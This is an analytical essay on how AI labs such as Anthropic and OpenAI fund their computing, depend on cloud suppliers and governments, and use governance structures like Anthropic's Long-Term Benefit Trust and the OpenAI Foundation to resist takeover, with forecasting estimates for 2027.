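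Limits imposed because a model is dangerous should also end once the danger has passed. OpenAI released GPT-2 after others had replicated it, and Anthropic sold a version of Mythos once the model had safeguards. Publishing the weights of an old closed model would add almost no risk once better open-weight models were available. If OpenAI and Anthropic still keep the weights of their retired models private at that point, their reasons are more likely to be commercial than safety-related.

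The labs do worst at sharing harmless information. Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The methods might help a careless developer build something dangerous, but a parameter count probably would not help anyone attack a power grid. OpenAI disclosed GPT-2's parameter count on the day it declined to release the model. Hawley reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5's safeguards also divert some requests that look like distillation. This protects Anthropic's business, though it could also stop someone from making a copy without safeguards.

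Lobbying for rules that would burden your own company is some evidence of sincerity. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a version of a safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so Anthropic's support doesn't refute Sacks. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, which suggests they saw the warnings as bad for business.

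The cryptography findings may be a clearer test of why a lab withholds details. Neither lab makes its money from encryption, so neither has an obvious commercial reason to hide a weakness once the affected systems are safe. If the details stay secret long after that, government pressure will be a more plausible reason than competition.

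## What pushes AI labs into the hands of larger firms?

Anthropic and OpenAI buy most of their computing power from other companies, several of which also build competing models. Neither lab yet earns enough to pay for everything it has ordered, so both need outside money. Firms that sell computing power have often supplied that money in exchange for shares, which is how Microsoft, Amazon and Google came to own large stakes in the two labs.

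### What the labs earn, lose and owe

Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest quarterly results look very different. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives Anthropic's results. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* gives OpenAI's, which the company shared only with investors. The contract totals come from a count in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

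| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss in that quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |
| Signed computing contracts | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year at the end of September, but investors who adjusted for the difference had been putting it at about $70 billion. Anthropic's rate was then about $71 billion. Operating losses are easier to compare, because a company that counts a partner's sales as revenue also has to count the partner's cut as a cost.

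Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is a poor measure of how much cash it needs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

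Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, easily covering the $2.4 billion it spent answering customers' requests, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. It spent at least another $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. The pressure on its finances comes mainly from developing the next models and from computers it has ordered but not yet received.

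If *R* is a lab's yearly revenue, *f* is the fraction that goes to sales partners and marketing, and *K* is its yearly computing bill, then the lab can pay the bill from sales only if

(1 − *f*) × *R* ≥ *K*

Tom's Hardware's figures put *f* at about 19% for Anthropic, and the average cost of its five largest computing deals at $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic would therefore need about $127 billion in yearly revenue to cover them, before paying any salaries. At the end of October, its revenue was running at $81 billion a year. If it stayed at that rate, Anthropic would be about $37 billion a year short once all five deals were running.

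Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone and may well reach $127 billion before the full compute bill arrives, but the bill is much more certain than the revenue. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. According to Financial Express, its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Meta, one of the biggest, has been trying to use Claude less.

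Anthropic's commitments, including leases and recent deals, total $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The smaller figure is more useful for forecasting whether Anthropic will face a cash crisis in 2027.

OpenAI is much further from covering its own costs. In February it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing. A July presentation raised this to $856 billion and projected that the company would burn $278 billion in cash, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, gives a lower estimate of $750 billion by 2030. The funding round that OpenAI was completing in November, worth at most $20 billion,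 would cover only about 7% of the projected cash burn.

### Why suppliers become shareholders

A lab has few places to buy computing on this scale. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the $1.57 trillion in contracts that AIStockWire counted. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It also pays SpaceX, which makes the rival Grok models, $1.25 billion a month to rent computers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic can cancel most of its SpaceX deals with 90 days' notice, but it can leave its Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts only in limited cases, such as a serious breach by the supplier.

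Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In 2025 the cloud partners kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic told investors its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. For instance, a cloud company short of chips has to choose between using them for its own models and using them for Claude.

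A supplier can afford to pay more for a lab's shares than other investors can, because some of the money comes back. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares and the lab spends the $10 billion on renting its computers. If 30% of the rent is profit, the company recovers $3 billion, so the shares really cost it $7 billion. A pension fund that thinks the same shares are worth $7 billion can't match the offer. (The figures are invented, and the advantage disappears if the lab would have rented those computers anyway.)

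| Larger firm | Lab | Stake or investment | What the lab has agreed to spend with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion, committed in February 2026 | $138 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% after the November 2026 listing | At least $110 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% after the listing | At least $121.3 billion |
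| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion |

Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI dates from OpenAI's restructuring as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose (Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter*). As part of the same restructuring, OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft bought no shares in OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, that round would have reduced its stake to about 23%.

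Amazon's terms with Anthropic are the best documented. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. It has also agreed to lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching targets for computing capacity. Amazon has no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

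Mint also reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, which seems to conflict with the 14.7%. The two figures may be based on different share counts. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are close to 15% of existing shares, but about 10.6% if we also count options and other rights that can be converted into shares. A forecasting question about whether Amazon will own more than 12% of Anthropic needs to specify which share count it uses.

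Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic's sales fell short, it would need the money more and might find it harder to get. Suppliers without voting rights could therefore have considerable influence over a lab in trouble, though they have little over one that is doing well.

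The suppliers also depend on the labs. About 45% of Oracle's order backlog may come from OpenAI, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). On 4 December, investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its internal plan, and Oracle's shares fell 9.4% in a day. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would probably rather accept later payments, or even shares, than lose its largest customer. Both labs have spread their business among rival suppliers, which makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate terms.

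### Purchases, hires and a merger

Larger firms have bought AI labs outright, but none has recently bought a leading one. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million. In 2023 the data company Databricks bought MosaicML, which trained open-weight models, for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price, and OpenAI's latest investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, so very few companies could afford either. The chance that another company will buy either lab by the end of 2027 is probably below 2%.

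Smaller labs are more likely acquisition targets. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars in infrastructure, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* suggests that promising start-ups without those resources could end up owned by the large firms their founders left.

A large firm that doesn't want to buy a whole start-up can instead license its technology and hire its key staff, in what is called a licence-and-hire deal. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi. Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. That June, Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, which built AI agents. In August, Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, reportedly for about $2.7 billion.

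Google used the method again in July 2025, when it paid a reported $2.4 billion to hire the leaders of Windsurf and license its technology. OpenAI had been trying to buy Windsurf, which makes coding tools. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company a few days later.

Such a deal gives the large firm the people it wants within days, usually without waiting for approval from competition authorities, and the fee lets the start-up repay its investors. But the people it hires can leave. Noam Shazeer moved to OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google hired him from Character.AI, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*.

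These deals can also make a forecasting question resolve misleadingly. "Will Microsoft acquire Inflection by the end of 2024?" would have resolved as no, even though Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff. A question about whether a lab will stay independent should also cover the loss of, say, half its researchers to one company.

xAI, the maker of Grok, joined a larger firm in a different way. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX, and merged them in February 2026. The reported terms valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, which would have given xAI's shareholders a fifth of the combined company. They included Humain, a Saudi AI company that had just put $3 billion into xAI and expected its stake to become SpaceX shares, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

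Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) notes that the merger gave xAI access to SpaceX's capital. A few months later, SpaceX raised about $75 billion on the stock market. xAI needed a lot of money, but so did OpenAI, and no one person controls both OpenAI and a richer company. The xAI case is therefore weak evidence of how other labs will raise money.

### Governments as customers, critics and shareholders

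A government can pressure a lab without owning any of it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of military work.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)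 by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any lab that runs a closed model has a similar ability, so the government could in principle use it against OpenAI or Google too. The argument would be much weaker against an open-weight model running on the military's own computers.

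The dispute doesn't seem to have pushed Anthropic towards a larger owner. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) observed that no company had listed at this size during a federal court fight, and investors bought the shares anyway.

Some governments already own all or part of an AI lab through state funds. A Chinese state fund has voting shares in DeepSeek, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund owns Humain. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, has put about $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable.

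In the United States, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed government stakes in AI companies to the Trump administration in 2025, and senior officials have discussed them since, according to Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*. In July 2026 OpenAI was in talks to give the government 5% of its shares, probably through a public fund like the one that pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*). Altman wanted other American AI companies to contribute 5% as well. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to transfer half the equity of the top AI companies to a public fund.

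OpenAI may have hoped to improve its relations with an administration that had just asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. A five percent stake in the company would be worth about $62 billion at its latest valuation, which is a high price for goodwill. But a public fund with no votes wouldn't weaken anyone's control of the company.

The federal government set a precedent in 2025 when it bought nearly 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. But an AI fund would probably need an act of Congress, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. When TIME asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" (CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). As of July, Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake. There is perhaps an 8% chance that the federal government will own shares in either company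 by the end of 2027.

### Selling shares to the public

A lab that sells shares to the public can raise money from investors who don't also sell it computers. In November 2026, Anthropic and its founders sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company and the rest to the founders. Investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

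Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price, which brought the total to $107.3 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists Google and Nvidia at $10 billion each; the chip maker AMD at $2.5 billion; Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron at $1 billion each; and the chip manufacturer TSMC at $500 million. All of them sell computing power, chips or parts that Anthropic uses directly or through its suppliers. Their shares carry no votes on most matters, and some of the purchases fulfil earlier promises.

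Suppliers provided about a quarter of the new money. In OpenAI's $110 billion private round of February 2026, Amazon and Nvidia committed $80 billion, or nearly three quarters. Judging by this comparison, a public listing makes a lab much less dependent on its suppliers for capital.

Neither Amazon nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold any shares in Anthropic's listing, and Alphabet's stake rose from about 12.6% to 13.7%. Together they own 28.4% of Anthropic, but a takeover would still need the founders' agreement in practice, because the founders hold a special voting share.

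Anthropic received about $104.8 billion after fees, enough to cover the hypothetical shortfall of $37 billion a year for a little under three years. It can sell more shares later, but the price will depend on investor sentiment. The shares fell to about $82 in late November, just under the offer price, and passed $110 on 1 December, as Pejic notes. If the share price were low when Anthropic next needed money, an offer from Google or Amazon would look more attractive.

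Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 and that this would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so given concerns about AI safety (Ma (2026), *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Later that month he said that OpenAI first had to be able to make confident claims about the safety of its models, and that he didn't want to add investor pressure while it worked on this. But he also thought it would be bad for the world if OpenAI waited too long (Raj (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*).

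Pejic gives a financial explanation. He argues that investors would want a heavy discount to buy shares in OpenAI instead of Anthropic, which has smaller losses. A listing might then value OpenAI well below its latest private valuation of $1.25 trillion. The lower price would raise less cash and make the company look weak.

OpenAI's difficulty in raising private money fits this account. The company first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $15–20 billion. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion.

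Altman's reason is also plausible, because a listed company has to publish its results every quarter and watch its share price every day, which could make it harder to delay a profitable model. Private investors want returns too, but they can be more patient. However, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called for slower development of powerful models, and his company still listed. So concern about safety doesn't rule out a listing, while losses as large as OpenAI's would make one difficult for any company.

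The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If safety is the main obstacle, OpenAI should list soon after it publishes safety claims it considers strong enough, even if its losses are still large. If money is the main obstacle, it should wait until its losses shrink or investors become more enthusiastic. The financial explanation seems better supported so far, so forecasters should probably give more weight to OpenAI's quarterly losses than to Altman's statements about timing.

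### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities can stop a large firm from taking over a lab, but so far they have mostly studied these deals or approved them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of revenue or profit, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds.

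The staff worried that such partnerships could make it costly for a lab to switch suppliers, give the cloud companies sensitive information, and make computing power and skilled staff harder for other developers to get. The report didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The concern about switching looks less serious now that both labs buy from several suppliers, but Anthropic has since told investors about the risks of depending on partners that are also rivals.

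The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several deals in more detail.

| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | The hiring counted as a merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside its powers, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' market share were too small |
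| Google and Anthropic | Outside its powers, November 2024 | Google hadn't gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside its powers, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence from 2019, but this hadn't grown into control |

Under the Inflection decision, a licence-and-hire deal can count as a merger in Britain even if nobody buys the company. In the other cases, the CMA never got as far as assessing whether the deal harmed competition. Large firms have an incentive to accept non-voting shares, which make it easier to show that they have no influence.

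In 2024, Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell outside the merger rules enforced by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Amazon would find it harder to avoid those rules again. The turnover test now requires a target's UK sales to be above £100 million, and Anthropic almost certainly passes it after earning $33 billion worldwide in nine months. If Amazon gained votes or a board seat, the CMA could probably investigate. This is a reason to expect suppliers such as Amazon to buy more non-voting shares rather than seek control.

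### New labs and new purchases

Researchers who leave large firms can start new labs, which works against concentration. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that will research machine learning, science and engineering. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to build models that can reason about the physical world.

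Discovery Loop and LeCun's company both kept ties to their founders' old employers. Google invested in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply its computing capacity, while Meta said it planned to partner with LeCun's company. A new lab can change its first arrangements later. But Discovery Loop began with an investor that is also its supplier and a potential competitor, a position that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, has spent years trying to manage.

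The leading labs also buy companies themselves. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. It also agreed to buy Statsig, which makes tools for testing software products, for $1.1 billion. That December, Anthropic bought Bun, which makes tools for running JavaScript programs and which Claude Code already used.

A high share price makes such purchases easier, because a lab can pay with new shares and keep its cash for computing. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it might spend some of the listing's proceeds on acquisitions, though it hadn't agreed to any large ones. The chance that OpenAI or Anthropic will announce a purchase worth $1 billion or more during 2027 is probably about 85%, far higher than the chance that anyone will buy either of them.

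## Can a legal structure keep a lab independent?

The few companies rich enough to buy Anthropic or OpenAI would also have to get past the labs' legal structures. Anthropic's seven founders can outvote all its other shareholders, and a charitable foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. These arrangements should let people who care about a lab's mission overrule investors who want a return. They protect a lab well against an unwanted buyer, but much less well against pressure from a supplier or a mass walkout by staff.

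### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of such a corporation can give up profit for the public good openly and on a large scale, while directors of an ordinary company can give up only a little, and only if they do it rarely and quietly. Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter, its founding legal document.

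Neither the statute nor the courts have specified how directors should strike this balance when the three conflict. A board could sell a lab to Google because Google's computers would speed up medical research, or refuse the same offer because Google might release models too hastily. The law also doesn't specify whether a lab should publish its weights, and a board could defend either openness or secrecy as a public benefit. The status is therefore almost useless for predicting a lab's release policy.

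The public can't enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form doesn't make directors accountable to anyone else. A company can also give up its public benefit status. xAI had it when it began in 2023 but had dropped it by the middle of 2024.

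### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Anthropic therefore added special shares that decide who chooses the directors. Financial Express describes five classes of share in the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None on most matters | Yes |
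| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on limited matters | No |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, the seven founders' company | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how Founder LLC votes, because each has one vote in it. Those four together own roughly 6% of the company. Each founder also holds Class A shares, which they vote individually and which carry another 1.6% of the general vote. If all seven agree, they cast about 61% of the general vote.

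This control can end. A founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The special share starts to expire once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. After that, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. A hostile bidder could then replace only about a third of them each year.

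The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Founder LLC and the Class A shareholders elect the other three, though in practice the founders choose them. Those three include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but they choose most of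 the board, which can.

The trust's power has grown a lot since OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. At the time, Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. At that point the trust elected only one of five directors, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It now elects four of seven, and those four could outvote the founders' three and replace Amodei, so the general counsel's assurance looks out of date.

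Shareholders can take the trust's powers away. Morley and colleagues explain that shareholders can amend the arrangement together with the trustees, or without them if a large enough majority agrees. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the thresholds in the charter that applied before the listing. From November 2025, shareholders could change the trust's powers with either 85% of the votes or the combined support of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the earliest class of preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares.

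A charter change also needed the support of 75% of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so at least three of the four directors the trust elects would have to vote to weaken it.

Companies usually convert preferred shares into common ones when they list, so the second formula has probably changed. If the 85% rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards it, the founders could meet it with about 70% of the Class A votes; if the special share doesn't count, they would need 85%. In either case, nobody could reach 85% without the founders, who own about 22% of Class A, so investors who dislike the trust would have to persuade them first.

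### How a foundation came to control OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Donations couldn't pay for the research they planned, so in 2019 they moved the staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Investors and employees in this "capped-profit" company could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to put investors' interests first. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

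On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. In Fried and Reiter's account, Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary but had no vote, and learned of the decision only minutes beforehand. Two days later the board named an interim chief executive from outside the company, and Microsoft said it would hire Altman and his colleagues. On 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned, and all but one of the remaining directors agreed to leave.

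OpenAI's directors had all the formal power they needed, but they couldn't make anyone work for them. One director had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But by then Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, so destroying OpenAI might only have moved its research to a company without that mission.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a large shareholder that no longer controlled the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have authority over the nonprofit, insisted that the nonprofit keep control, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the profit cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

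The foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and employees 47%. But the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can veto some major transactions and any change to the company's public purpose. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

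Microsoft can't appoint any of OpenAI's directors, though the 2025 agreement lets it use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Holders of two thirds of the shares outside the foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any year. Microsoft started with about 36% of those shares, enough to block a removal but not to carry one out. Later funding rounds may have reduced its stake below the third it needs to block one. Removing directors would achieve little anyway, because the foundation could appoint like-minded replacements the same day.

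Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, has tried to change its course from outside. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer within days. He had also sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and another founder had broken a founding agreement. He dropped that case and brought a similar one two months later. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

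The verdict leaves the attorneys general as the main outsiders who can enforce the 2025 terms. Jesse Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask them to relax those terms if investors disliked the structure when the company tried to list. There is perhaps a 15% chance that OpenAI will publicly seek such a change by the end of 2027. It has little reason to reopen the agreement before it lists, and the listing may be delayed.

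### A hostile bid, a friendly sale and a threat

Suppose a company makes a hostile bid for Anthropic at twice the market price, and everyone except the founders sells. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares would generally become voting shares once an unrelated buyer owned them. The bidder would still have less than 49.9% of the general votes and couldn't elect a single director. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic told investors its structure could make an unwanted merger more difficult. As long as four founders refuse to sell, such a merger would be closer to impossible.

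A bidder for OpenAI could buy every share outside the foundation and still not appoint any directors. Musk made his offer to the nonprofit itself, which has no shareholders for a bidder to win over. His bid may still have mattered, because it put a public price on the control OpenAI was planning to take away from the nonprofit, and charities aren't supposed to give up valuable property for less than it's worth. The foundation ended up keeping control, along with shares then worth about $130 billion, but the attorneys general might have insisted on the same terms without Musk's bid.

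If Anthropic's founders wanted to sell the company, they could probably supply most of the votes needed. A merger under Delaware law usually needs the approval of the board and then of shareholders with a majority of the votes. Four founders could approve the merger as shareholders on their own. On the board, their three directors would need one more vote, from a director whom the trust elected. The trustees could replace that director if they heard about the plan in time. The old charter gave them five days to act before Anthropic transferred shares with half or more of the votes. If the trustees liked the deal, nothing else in the structure would prevent it.

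Altman has no special shares, so a friendly sale of OpenAI would need the foundation's agreement. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people would approve the sale twice, and the attorneys general would be the only independent check.

A company might avoid a shareholder vote by licensing a lab's technology and hiring its researchers instead of buying the lab. Neither trustees nor a foundation can stop researchers from changing jobs, and Microsoft came close to hiring most of OpenAI's staff in 2023.

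Votes are even less useful when a supplier threatens to withhold computing power, perhaps to make a lab delay a competing product. Suppose the supplier provides a fraction *s* of the lab's computing, the lab earns *R* a year, and it would need *t* years to find a replacement. If sales fall in proportion to computing, a lab that cares only about money will give in when

*s* × *R* × *t* > *D*

where *D* is the cost of doing what the supplier wants. Voting rights don't appear in the inequality at all. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to about $68 billion a year. A supplier that provided 30% of its computing and took six months to replace could therefore cost it about $10 billion. At 15% and three months, the loss would be about $2.5 billion. (The percentages and delays are invented.)

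Cash and multiple suppliers protect a lab better than votes do. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing, according to The Tech Portal. Suppliers also depend on the labs, so an open threat seems less likely than slow deliveries or worse terms at the next negotiation.

Special voting rights let directors accept a loss without fearing that shareholders will remove them. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders' votes make this promise easier to keep when shareholders want a faster release. But they would have made no difference in June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of a government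 order.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a promise that could in theory lead it to give up its independence. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

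OpenAI could keep this promise by sharing research or lending computers and staff while remaining a separate company. The charter doesn't promise a merger, although people often call this a merge-and-assist clause. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), resolved with OpenAI still having such a clause on 1 January 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind having none. In late 2025, 27 forecasters on a related Metaculus question gave a 12% chance that OpenAI would act on the promise before 2031.

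That figure looks too high, and 4% seems more reasonable. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and how close it is. OpenAI also can't pay for its computing contracts unless it keeps selling models. Anthropic led the public rankings in early December 2026 and talks about safety as much as any lab, yet OpenAI was competing hard with it.

The law would at least permit OpenAI to keep the promise. On safety matters, its directors must consider only the mission, so they could stop competing for safety reasons without breaching their duty to shareholders. A merger would need more, including the foundation's consent, the other lab's agreement and clearance from competition authorities.

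OpenAI's directors approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic during the 2023 crisis, and he declined. They also wanted him to replace Altman, so they were probably trying to find a leader more than to follow the charter. The charter's promise probably has a less than 1% chance of leading to a merger before 2031.

### Protecting the mission from shareholders

Anthropic justifies its structure by pointing to externalities, which are costs or benefits that a deal creates for people who took no part in it. A business customer can demand a lower price for a faulty model, but someone hurt in an attack planned with the model never had a contract with the lab. Shareholders bear little of that harm, so directors who answer only to them will probably take too many risks. The argument is stronger for AI than for most industries because the possible harm to outsiders is so large.

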